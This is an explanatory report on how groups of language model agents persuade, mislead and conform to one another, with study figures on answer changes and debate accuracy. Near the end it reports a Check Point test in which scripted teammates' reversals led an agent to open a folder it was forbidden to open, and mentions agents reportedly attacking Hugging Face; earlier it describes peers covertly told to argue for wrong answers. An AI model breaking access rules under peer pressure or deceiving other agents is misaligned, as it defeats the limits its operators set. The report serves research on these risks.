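# Persuasion and manipulation among language model agents in group decisions

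## How groups of language model agents reach decisions

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. A language model agent is an LLM with a role, a goal and the ability to send messages or take actions, such as searching the web. A group of agents can work on one question by exchanging messages over several rounds, revising their answers and reaching a single decision. The messages carry facts and arguments, and they change other agents' answers, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the merits of the case. Researchers who work on persuasion among agents study which messages change a group's decision and whether they make it better or worse.

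Companies already sell such groups. xAI launched Grok 4.20 in March 2026, promising four independent agents that "debate each other" over the user's question, in a message reprinted in LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Launched With Multi-Agent Architecture for Deeper Reasoning* (2026). Later that month Microsoft announced Model Council in *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026). Model Council puts one question to a GPT agent and a Claude agent at the same time and, according to Microsoft's support page, keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge. The agents write their reports separately, so neither can persuade the other. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes another use, in policy, politics and city planning, where agents stand in for stakeholders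 and the people running the simulation look for trade-offs or likely reactions before the real deliberation starts. Such questions have no answer key, so it is hard to notice when the agents have persuaded each other of a poor conclusion.

### From first answers to a decision

In deliberation, agents read one another's messages over several rounds and may revise their answers before the group decides. Multi-agent debate is a common form of deliberation. Each agent first answers alone, then reads what the others wrote, usually an answer with reasons, and keeps or changes its own answer. Reading and revising can repeat. A decision rule then turns the final answers into one.

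Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, used a fairly typical setup. For each task, a program wrote three expert personas, such as a medical expert, a scientist and a student, and a single model played all of them. The agents spoke for one to five turns and could recall messages from at most two turns. When the agents decided by vote, they began voting after the third turn, and if they tied, they talked for another round and voted again.

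By default, the agents in Kaesberg and colleagues' study answered in turn, so later speakers could read earlier solutions before writing their own. The researchers had to add a separate procedure, All-Agents Drafting, so that every agent drafted a solution before any contact with the others. This independent first answer is easy to leave out of a study's design, but without it researchers can't tell what an agent would have answered on its own.

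### Three decision rules

Under **majority vote**, the answer with more than half of the votes wins. With more than two options, many systems take the answer with the most votes. A persuasive message affects the decision only if it changes enough votes to change the winner. In a group of three that splits two to one, persuading one agent in the majority to switch reverses the decision, while persuading the lone dissenter leaves it the same. A secret ballot at the end does not undo this influence, because the messages have already swayed agents during the discussion.

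**Unanimity** comes in two forms, which present a persuader with different tasks. In the first, the agents vote once on a proposal and a single refusal blocks it. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, adopt an old result from the economics of organizations that requiring everyone's approval lets through fewer bad proposals but rejects more good ones. An agent that wants a proposal approved has to convince every other voter, but it can block one by convincing a single voter, or by voting against it if it has a vote itself.

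In the second form, the agents talk until they all agree. A lone dissenter can still hold up the decision, but in every round it reads messages from the other agents, who all press it toward the same answer. Kaesberg and colleagues argue that repeated checks for agreement make a group harder for any single agent to mislead. That seems right as long as the agents really check. In their experiments, discussions that had to end in agreement (of a majority, two thirds or everyone) took 1.42 rounds on average, which suggests that dissent rarely lasted long.

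The remaining rule gives the decision to a **representative agent**, which hears the rest and then decides alone. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, study this case with one representative and five peers. Each peer submits an answer and a rationale, the representative reads all five in random order, and its answer goes to the user. xAI documents the same arrangement for its multi-agent model, where a "leader agent" draws the discussion together and presents the result. There is no vote, so one misleading message can change the group's decision if it persuades the representative, even when the other four are sound. The number of peers on one side can also sway the representative, even when all their arguments are bad.

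### Why independence matters

If three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single agent. With five such agents, the figure is 83.7%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems*, if voters judge independently and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

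If the second and third agents copy the first, the group casts three votes but makes only one judgment, so the majority is right as often as the first agent is, 70% of the time. The same is true if only the second agent copies the first, because their two votes form a majority and the third agent cannot change the outcome, even if it judges independently.

Copying can also be partial. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, analyses a standard model with an outside opinion leader, who has no vote. Each voter adopts the leader's answer with probability $\pi$ and otherwise judges alone. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes comes out at $\pi^2$. So voters who follow the leader half of the time have a correlation of only 0.25, which sounds mild. Put three of them, each right 70% of the time, through the arithmetic:

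- When the leader is right, each voter is right with probability 0.85, and the majority with probability 0.939.
- When the leader is wrong, those figures drop to 0.35 and 0.282.
- Overall the majority is right with probability $0.7 \times 0.939 + 0.3 \times 0.282 = 0.742$.

Half of the gain from voting is lost, but each voter is still right 70% of the time, so testing the agents individually would not reveal the loss. In a group of agents, the "leader" might be a document they all read or one persuasive message.

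Copying also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time give the same answer in 37% of cases, and when they do, they are right 92.7% of the time. If two of them copy the first, all three always agree, but they are right only 70% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a user who sees only the verdicts cannot tell whether a unanimous panel is right.

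Agents that never communicate can still tend to make the same mistakes. According to the encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems, votes can be dependent even when no voter influenced another, because voters share evidence and habits of thought. Language models seem to be an extreme case. Li and Hai collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models on four kinds of checking task, such as fact verification and code review. When they drew several answers from the same model, the estimated correlation of the underlying errors had a median of 1.00, and a majority of three such answers did almost no better than a single answer. Openly available models from different families still showed average correlations close to 0.6. A group that consists of one model in three roles may therefore start out voting almost as if its members copied one another. Giving them different roles could reduce the correlation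 somewhat, but Li and Hai did not test that.

Discussion can still improve a group's decision. A vote alone counts agents equally, even when one has stronger evidence than another. Agents may also hold separate pieces of evidence, such as an error log and a release history, that mean little until someone compares them. In *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2022) built a mathematical model of opinion formation, with no language models in it, and found that talking before a vote generally helps for reasons like these. They also found five systematic exceptions, all caused by counting widely shared evidence too many times. Experimenters have to measure whether language model agents gain more from pooling evidence than they lose in independence.

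### Persuasion and belief

Persuasion here means changing another agent's answer or stance through the content or form of a message. The term is neutral and includes cases where one agent points out another's arithmetic error and the other corrects its answer.

Here, an agent's belief means its measured tendency to give a certain answer. The term does not imply that the agent has an inner conviction, and the measurements cannot reveal one. Pitre and colleagues record a stance in every round, either as a rating from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) or, for multiple-choice questions, as the chosen option. Another method is to ask the same question many times, so that an agent that picks option A in 14 of 20 runs has a belief in A of 0.7. A stance change is a measured change in any of these quantities. Because an agent may tell the group one thing and answer another when asked separately,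 experimenters sometimes add a belief probe, a fixed question that they put to the agent after each round, outside the discussion.

Conformity is adopting an answer because others hold it, whatever their reasons. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people often go along with a majority even when it is wrong. Ko and colleagues modelled part of their experiment on his, varying how many of the five peers argued for a wrong answer. Conforming can be reasonable. If the others are competent and judged independently, their number is good evidence, as the 78.4% shows. But a conforming agent usually cannot see whether the others judged independently.

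### Deception and manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes deception as tricking someone into adopting a faulty belief. An agent that passes on a wrong figure in good faith misinforms its colleagues but hardly deceives them. A workable test for agents is that the sender deceives if it leads the receiver to a false answer when its own information indicated otherwise, or when it was instructed to argue for something false. An experimenter can check both conditions by reading the sender's prompt and the material it had. The adversarial peers in Ko and colleagues' experiment clearly meet this test, since they were covertly instructed to pick an incorrect answer and build a plausible rationale for it.

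Manipulation is harder to pin down, and philosophers have not settled on a definition. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation sorts most proposals into three families:

- *Bypassing reason.* The influence gets around the target's deliberation, perhaps because the target does not notice it. This fits subliminal advertising, but peer pressure and nagging are in plain view and most people still call them manipulative.
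- *Trickery.* The manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, which may be a false belief but also an unwarranted fear, or a bad reason in the guise of a good one. Charm and nagging are difficult to fit in here.
- *Pressure.* The manipulator makes refusal costly without going as far as coercion. This covers nagging well and says little about lies.

Joel Rudinow's 1978 account combines two of these, saying that a manipulator works by deception "or by playing upon a supposed weakness" of the target. Following Rudinow, this report defines manipulation as persuasion that works by deceiving the receiver or by exploiting a weakness in how it weighs reasons. Critics object that such two-part definitions don't explain what the parts have in common. This is a fair objection to a theory of manipulation, but it matters less for an experiment, where the two parts require different measurements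 anyway.

Unlike much of the literature, this definition does not depend on what the sender intended. Some philosophers require an intention to lead the target astray. Others require less. For Marcia Baron, recklessness about the means is enough, and for Michael Klenk, so is disregard for whether the influence shows the target any real reasons. The entry on manipulation lists several options for software, from dropping the requirement altogether to speaking only of "manipulation-like" influence, but endorses none of them. Researchers can vary a message and measure its effect on the receiver, whereas a model's intentions are disputed, so a definition based on how the message works is easier to use. The drawback is that some messages will count as manipulative even though no human or machine intended to manipulate.

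The definition is easier to apply if one asks whether the message is true and whether it would still influence the receiver if it were worded neutrally.

Suppose a group of agents is choosing between two suppliers, and one agent writes that supplier B delivered late on 3 of its last 20 orders. If the records confirm this and the bare sentence changes a colleague's answer, the message passes both tests and counts as ordinary persuasion. If B was late only once and the sender had the records, the message fails the first test and is deceptive. If the figure is correct but doesn't change the colleague's answer until the sender adds that only a reckless team would trust B, the message fails the second test, because the wording changed the answer rather than the fact. The encyclopedia cites some evidence of a similar effect in humans. Patients more readily choose an operation with a 90% survival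 rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, though the odds are the same.

Failing the second test suggests that a message is manipulative but doesn't prove it, because wording can carry information. For example, "I checked this twice" is a reason to trust a figure, and a neutral rewrite would delete it. A neutral wording also isn't always available, since the surgeon has to mention either survival or death first. Experimenters can avoid this problem by comparing two wordings of the same facts without deciding which is neutral.

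The tests also fail to detect misleading omissions. If an agent reports supplier B's three late deliveries but leaves out supplier A's nine, its message passes both because it is true and plainly worded. To catch the omission, someone has to compare the message with all the information the sender had.

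## Telling persuasion apart from copying and chance

Suppose an agent answers B, reads three messages that argue for C, and then answers C. The arguments may have persuaded it, but the switch could have other causes. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the agent might have answered C on a second try anyway. It may also have used the extra turn to find its own mistake. Or it may have gone along with C because three others held it, in which case worse arguments, or none, would have had the same effect.

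Experimenters try to separate persuasion from copying and chance by running the same agent under different conditions. A solo control gives the agent the same number of turns without its peers' messages, so any changes in its answer come from chance or from thinking again. Experimenters also show the agent its peers' answers without the reasons, to estimate how much the number of peers who hold an answer influences it.

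### Answers that change without any peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, made all of these comparisons on the same set of answers. Five copies of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The researchers took 1,040 questions on which the five had disagreed and had each agent answer again in three separate calls, all starting from its first answer. In one call the agent reconsidered alone, in another it saw the other four agents' answers, and in the last it saw their answers and their reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases:

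| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when it reconsidered alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Held firm alone, but took a peer's answer after seeing only answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Held firm in both of those calls, but took a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% |

Agents changed their answers in 46.9% of cases after seeing their peers' answers, but this figure overstates the peers' influence. In the solo control, 55.1% of these agents also changed their answer when they reconsidered alone, though not always to the same one. Hao and colleagues therefore reserve the term "strict conformity" for the 960 cases in the second row, in which agents switched after seeing their peers' answers but not when alone. They make up 29.3% of the agents that held firm alone.

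The 487 cases in the third row look most like persuasion by argument, but the count could be too low or too high. It misses agents that follow bare answers but would also have found the reasons convincing, because they count as conformers. It may also include agents whose answers changed by chance in the last call, since a single solo call cannot rule that out.

Chance can produce a lot of disagreement. Hao and colleagues gave five copies of a model the same prompts and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The copies still disagreed on more than a fifth of the questions. The wording of the prompt also affects how often agents change their answers. On a smaller set of graduate-level science questions, agents that saw their earlier answer changed it 8.8% of the time when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. If the debate prompt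 tells agents to reconsider but the solo control uses milder wording, researchers would mistake the effect of the wording for the influence of peers.

Models also differ a great deal in how often they change their answers without seeing their peers' answers. On the MMLU-Pro questions where a model's copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when working alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it less likely to change its own. Without the solo control, Qwen3-Plus would have appeared to give way to its peers nearly half of the time.

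Whether switching helped depends on whether any peer had the correct answer. Of the 960 conforming GPT-4o agents, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. Of the 487 that switched only after reading the reasoning, 146 went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong, so the arguments don't seem to have led agents to the truth any better than the bare answers did. But about half of the wrong agents that kept their answers when alone had no correct peer to learn from. When Hao and colleagues looked only at wrong agents with at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers shared the agent's starting answer, helpful switches were more common than harmful ones by 8 to 9 percentage points.

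The agents' first answers predicted fairly well which of them would adopt a peer's answer, but not whether the switch would help. When the one-fifth of agents most likely to switch were prompted to judge independently, helpful and harmful switches both became rarer, and accuracy showed no detectable gain.

### The effect of a peer's answer and its reasoning

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an agent reads a message. They used three fairly small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, because researchers can read and alter their internal workings. Three copies of one model answered alone and then debated for three rounds. The same agents also completed a solo control of the same length.

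Batra and colleagues divided their 2,400 questions equally among knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgment, and safety and refusal. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. The other 700, such as whether legislators should face strict term limits, do not, so a switch on one of them shows that an agent was influenced but not whether its answer improved. Claude Opus 5 wrote 610 of the questions, and no human independently checked the reference answers for these.

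To measure influence more finely than by counting switches, they calculated an adoption margin. If an agent's previous answer was X and a disagreeing peer answered Y, the margin is

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each answer at the moment of choosing. The margin is negative while the agent prefers its own answer and positive once it prefers the peer's. It can therefore register a message that makes an agent less sure without changing its answer. The unit is the logit, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of Y over X by about 2.7.

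Batra and colleagues then edited the peers' messages. One version kept only the line with the final answer, and another kept the reasoning but removed that line. On Qwen, the complete message raised the margin by 1.95 logits compared with no peer message, the reasoning alone by 1.31, and the bare answer by 0.59. If an agent gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the peer's answer 20%, the margin starts at −1.39. The average complete message would raise it to 0.56, enough to switch the agent's answer. The reasoning alone would raise it to −0.08, just short of a switch, and the bare answer to −0.80.

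By this measure, reasoning accounts for 69% of the two separate effects combined on Qwen (1.31 out of 1.90) and 60% on Gemma. For Llama, Batra and colleagues give a share only for values questions, 66%. These shares probably overstate the power of argument, because several sentences of reasoning for Y usually give Y away even without the final line. The two effects add up to roughly the complete message's effect only on Qwen. Their sum is 0.69 logits too low on Llama and 0.43 too high on Gemma.

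Hao and colleagues found that bare answers moved twice as many agents as reasoning moved afterwards, but they attributed to bare answers every agent that either bare answers or reasoning could have moved. Batra and colleagues measured each part separately, so the two findings may not conflict. The studies also used different models, and GPT-4o may have been more inclined to go along.

Text can also persuade agents just by looking like an argument. Hao and colleagues tested this by having a single peer give a wrong answer in one of four ways: with nothing added, with a claim that it was correct, with generic text that did nothing to solve the question (in effect a placebo), or with a plausible but wrong argument about the question itself. The table gives the share of agents that adopted the wrong answer.

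| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Compared with the claim of correctness, the generic text made GPT-4o more likely to change its answer, made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to, and had little effect on Qwen3-Plus. All three followed the specific argument more often than the generic text. This is decent evidence that they respond to what an argument says, but not proof, because the specific arguments were also about 100 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one). The absolute rates mean little because Hao and colleagues picked the 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had already moved from right to wrong, and in nearly half of them the "previous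 answer" they showed to the agent was not the one it had given.

### Answers fixed before the reasoning

Batra and colleagues also tried to find out when an agent changes its answer. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, removed the written reasoning, and forced the model to answer right after reading the round's message. If the forced answer matched the agent's new answer, they counted the change as settled before the reasoning began.

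| Model | Fixed before any reasoning, in debate | Same, in the solo control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Peers' arguments may well have convinced these agents, who had read them before they had to answer. But the result is a reason to doubt an agent's own account of why it changed its mind. An agent may write that it recalculated and arrived at C when the model would have answered C before recalculating anything. So, at least for about half of the changes in debate, the careful reasons in a transcript are poor evidence that reasoning produced the switch.

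Two checks on Qwen complicate this a little. Replacing the agent's reasoning with neutral filler of the same length left the gap between debate and solo control roughly unchanged, so the amount of text before the answer does not explain the gap. Replacing the reasoning with reasoning about a different question shrank the gap from 43.0 points to 4.6. Batra and colleagues infer that unrelated reasoning destroys the effect, but most of the shrinkage came from the solo agents, whose rate rose to 48.0%, while the debating agents' rate fell only to 52.6%. Many of the questions have just two options, so perhaps anything that makes a solo agent abandon its old answer moves it to the new one. The solo rate would then be a less stable baseline than it seems.

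### Labels on the source

In a debate, each agent sees its own previous response next to those of its peers. Batra and colleagues swapped only the labels, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own. This moved the margin toward that text by 0.75 logits on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. A peer's message is therefore at some disadvantage because agents favor text labeled as their own, and any comparison of arguments needs to hold the labels constant.

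They then described the peer in a short bracketed remark as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The figures are shifts in the margin, measured in logits.

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of member of the public | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.793 |
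| Strong instead of poor track record | 0.560 | 0.876 | 1.905 |

A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description in all three models. The comparison in the table is somewhat uneven, because a poor record is a warning and being a member of the public is not. The record might also simply make a bigger difference inside the model, so Batra and colleagues scaled the two differences to the same size before copying internal states from one run to another. The record still had 3.7 times the effect of the credential on Qwen, 14.3 times on Llama and 1.4 times on Gemma. The finding that the record matters more than the credential therefore looks reliable, but the size of its advantage varies between models. The agents also had no means of checking the record, so a dishonest agent could claim a good one as easily as an honest agent could.

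In a final set of experiments, Batra and colleagues tested how peers' messages affect a model's answer. Most language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. When the researchers blocked attention between the peers' messages and everything after them, the influence vanished on Llama and Gemma. About a fifth of it survived on Qwen, because 24 of Qwen's 32 layers carry information forward in another way. Examining attention alone would therefore miss part of the influence on such a model.

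### What the group gains

Despite this influence, debate made the groups only slightly more accurate. Batra and colleagues compared a majority vote on the first answers with a vote after three rounds of debate. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.2% on Qwen and by the same 1.2 points on Gemma. On Llama it went from 77.3% to 77.8%, too little to distinguish from no change. They excluded questions where any agent failed to give a readable answer. Such failures were most common in the first round, and including those questions would have inflated the gain to about three points.

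Unanimous wrong answers became more common. Compared with the solo control, their share rose by 3.1 percentage points on Qwen, 3.6 on Gemma and 7.4 on Llama, where it went from 11.8% of questions to 19.2%. Debate mostly turned existing majorities into unanimous groups. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended in full agreement, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. If that majority was wrong, all three agents ended on its answer 76% of the time on both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% on Qwen and 43% on Llama when agents worked alone.

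Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong on a question. Three independent agents count as three voters, and three that always succeed or fail together count as one. After three rounds of debate the groups were down to 1.07 effective voters on every model, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. The solo groups had between 1.27 and 1.62, so they were far from independent either, which is unsurprising for three copies of one model. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, while the solo groups kept 1.70 to 2.10.

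Hao and colleagues found that a group's majority answers were no more accurate after agents read one another's reasoning than after they reconsidered alone. Over 4,900 questions, majority accuracy rose from 76.22% on the first answers to 77.35% in both conditions, though reading one another's reasoning took 57% more tokens. Compared with the solo control, the exchange made the majority answer right on 107 questions and wrong on another 107. Without that control, the whole gain of 1.1 points would have appeared to come from debate.

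In both studies, every agent in a group ran on the same model. Neither study tested whether agents gain more from talking when they run on different models or have different evidence.

### Following the majority without arguments

Agents are more likely to abandon their answer when more peers disagree with it, and seeing the peers' reasoning adds to this effect only in some situations. Hao and colleagues studied agents that started with the right answer and kept it when alone. When none of the four peers shared that answer, 68.4% of the agents adopted a wrong one after seeing only the peers' answers, and 95.9% did so after also reading their reasoning. When three of the four peers shared it, the figures were 6.3% and 6.5%. The two groups differ in size (98 cases and 768), but the pattern suggests that a test of whether arguments sway agents could easily find no effect if most peers already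 agree with the agent.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied agents that exchanged no arguments. A program randomly gave each agent one of two opinions. It then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it a list of the other agents and their current opinions, and asked it to choose again. Neither opinion was correct, and the prompt did not ask the agents to agree. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, explains that the opinions were random letters because agents might have favored words like "yes" or "no" regardless of what the others chose. *Science Advances* published De Marzo and colleagues' study in 2026 under a slightly longer title, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

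If $N_A$ of the $N$ agents hold opinion A and $N_B$ hold opinion B, the group's lean toward A is $g = (N_A - N_B)/N$, which runs from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent chooses A turned out to follow

$$P(g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta g) + 1\right]$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function and $\beta$, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, is a number that depends on the model and the size of the group. With $\beta = 0$ the agent tosses a coin. Physicists use the same formula to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up.

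In a group of 50 with 30 agents for A and 20 for B, the lean is 0.2. If $\beta = 1$, the agent chooses A with a probability of about 60%, which is A's share of the group, so the lead tends neither to grow nor to shrink. If $\beta = 3.75$, which matches how quickly groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents came to agree, the probability is 82%. Each new choice then tends to widen the lead, and before long nearly everyone holds A. The program had assigned the opinions at random, so an accidental early lead can be enough to make such a group unanimous.

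Full agreement within a reasonable time requires $\beta$ to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, about 2 for 50 agents. For most models $\beta$ falls as the group grows, so agreement becomes unlikely beyond a certain size. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, and found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. In runs with 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus also always reached full agreement, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did, and the formula fit GPT-3.5 Turbo poorly. The more capable models followed the majority more closely, but all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for the models of 2026.

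Following the majority is a sensible way to reach agreement when the two options are meaningless and there is nothing else to go on. De Marzo told Dolan that the setup was deliberately minimal, with "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". A follow-up by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, which had not been peer reviewed when Dolan described it, used questions with correct answers. Models that always judged the length of lines correctly when alone began to give wrong answers once the prompt said that other participants had answered wrongly. They conformed more to "scientists" and "judges" than to "kids" or "chatbots". This is slightly at odds with the weak effect of credentials on Qwen and Llama, though a whole group of scientists is a different source from one professor.

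On real topics, an agent's own leanings also affect its answers. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (October 2025), Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed agents in simulated social networks and asked them yes-or-no questions, for example about green energy. The prompt gave the agent's previous answer and the percentages of its peers who agreed or disagreed with it. It included no reasons, and the agent could reply only "Yes" or "No".

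The response was again S-shaped. Agents rarely switched when few peers disagreed, but the switching rate rose sharply around a threshold and then levelled off. Gemini 1.5 Flash needed more than 70% of its peers to disagree before it switched. GPT-4o-mini, another 2024 model, switched even when the dissenters were a minority, so its behaviour is hard to describe as following the majority. The stability at low levels of disagreement makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the prompt, unlike the one De Marzo and colleagues used, told agents to take their peers' responses into account, so the thresholds partly measure how far each model follows that instruction.

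Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that switching an agent from yes to no took a different amount of pressure than switching it from no to yes, and that the easier direction depended on how the question was worded. When a question concerned a core value, agents that had said yes resisted opposition, while agents that had said no switched easily. The pattern reversed when the question concerned an attitude, such as a feeling toward green energy. The formula for random letters treats A and B alike, so for a real question it would need another term for the agent's own bias. Experimenters who test arguments for only one side, such as approving a project, may be measuring that bias along with the effect of the arguments. Testing arguments for both sides would reveal the difference.

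### When arguments backfire and example works

In everything so far, an agent was choosing between answers. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Viljami Laurmaa, a research engineer at the security company Check Point, reports testing whether teammates could get an agent to break a rule. The agent belonged to a finance team and had to write a report that required a file from a folder its instructions forbade it to open. The correct move was to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten teammates, all of which Check Point had scripted.

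When no teammate pressed it, the agent opened the folder in 33% of runs. Direct arguments made it more obedient:

- Teammates who insisted that the restriction no longer applied, and claimed that several of them had already read the file, brought the rate down to 11%.
- Weighing the cost of three blocked tickets against a brief look at the folder brought it down to 9%.
- A teammate who had helped earlier and now asked for a favour in return brought it down to 17%.

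Seeing teammates change their minds did make the agent more likely to break the rule. In these runs, teammates first posted that they would respect the rule, then later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and asked for nothing. One reversal raised the rate of rule-breaking from 33% to 48%. In the main experiment, which had its own baseline, the agent broke the rule in 44% of runs with no reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight.

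Laurmaa suggests that a reversal after initial agreement signals new information, while pressure is easier to recognise when a teammate argues for a violation from the start. This is plausible, and it would also explain why arguments failed here but were so influential in the question-answering experiments, since developers train models to resist arguments for breaking rules but not good arguments about subjects like chemistry. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of teammates changing their minds from the effect of how many broke the rule. That would take a condition in which the same number of teammates open the folder without first promising not to. When the agent did explain a violation, it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. Such a message must have been on the board in at least some of these runs, and the reversals may have worked by making it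 believable.

The agent's own explanations were of little use for finding the cause of the violations. It never mentioned a teammate in the more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, and it gave no explanation in about 90% of them. Agents do sometimes mention their peers. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the OpenAI agents that attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 reasoned that they should continue because of "peers doing it". This does not prove that their peers caused them to continue, since they might have done so anyway. Check Point could attribute the violations to teammates because it had repeated the same task with and without the reversals.

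The figures should still be read with caution. Check Point sells software that blocks this kind of agent behaviour, and Laurmaa's article ends by recommending it. He tested one model, described only as a leading frontier model, and doesn't report the number of runs behind each percentage or any margin of error. Check Point had also tuned the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half of the time, which makes the effect of small nudges easier to see. Real teammates might post messages quite different from the scripted ones, although Laurmaa reports that messages from agents that had actually broken the rule worked just as well. The rate rose steadily as more teammates reversed, so the direction of the main result is hard to dismiss, but the numbers could be very different with another model or a rule with higher stakes.

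## The arguments agents use without being told to persuade

In the experiments described so far, researchers often scripted, edited or removed the messages that agents read. Agents also write their own arguments when told only to deliberate, and these may differ from those they write when told to persuade. Several teams have collected such arguments, sorted them by type, and examined which types were associated with changed votes.

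### Proposing laws and voting on them

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) had language models write laws together in an adaptation of Nomic, a 1982 game in which players change the rules as they play. Each game began with a legal dilemma about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, justified it, voted for one proposal (possibly its own) and explained its vote. The agents could read all earlier proposals, justifications, votes and scores.

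A winning proposal earned 10 points and a tie earned 5. Nobody told the agents how to argue, but the points gave them a reason to seek votes, so the deliberation was not quite neutral. Ten open-source models played 24 games with one another, for a total of 120 rounds. In separate games, five copies of a single model played together.

Hota and Jokinen had two models, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, label each rule, justification and vote explanation with one dominant theme out of ten. They compared these labels with human ones on a tenth of the records using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was at least 0.82 for vote explanations and at least 0.72 for rules. For justifications, where most of the arguing happens, it was 0.71 with Llama 3 and 0.61 with Gemma 3.

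In the mixed groups, fairness was the main theme of roughly 40 to 60% of the texts, and legality of another 15 to 25%. Harm was the main theme of 30 to 40% of the justifications about the self-driving car but fewer than 10% in a case about discrimination. The odds that harm was the main theme were 2.78 times as high in agents' justifications of their rules as in the rules themselves, while the odds for legality were 0.31 times as high. Groups of identical models relied more on fairness and legality, and harm rarely exceeded 15% in any case.

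NomicLaw's coding scheme had no category for loss or permanence. "Harm" covered phrases like "prevents harm" and "reduces future risk", so a warning about an irreversible injury would probably get the same label as a promise of fewer accidents. The results therefore don't show how often agents use loss framing or irreversibility claims unprompted, though the logs Hota and Jokinen published could be recoded to find out. Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, found a related tendency when models discussed whether to fund an item fully, partly or not at all. Caution about the amount was one of the biases that drove their exchanges, along with ethical concerns and a pull toward consensus.

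### Who won, and who voted with whom

Some models won far more often than others. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of the 120 mixed rounds and Llama 2 won 16, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. Thirty rounds had no winner. But Hota and Jokinen did not test whether proposals with a particular theme won more votes, so the common appeals to fairness may not have persuaded any agents.

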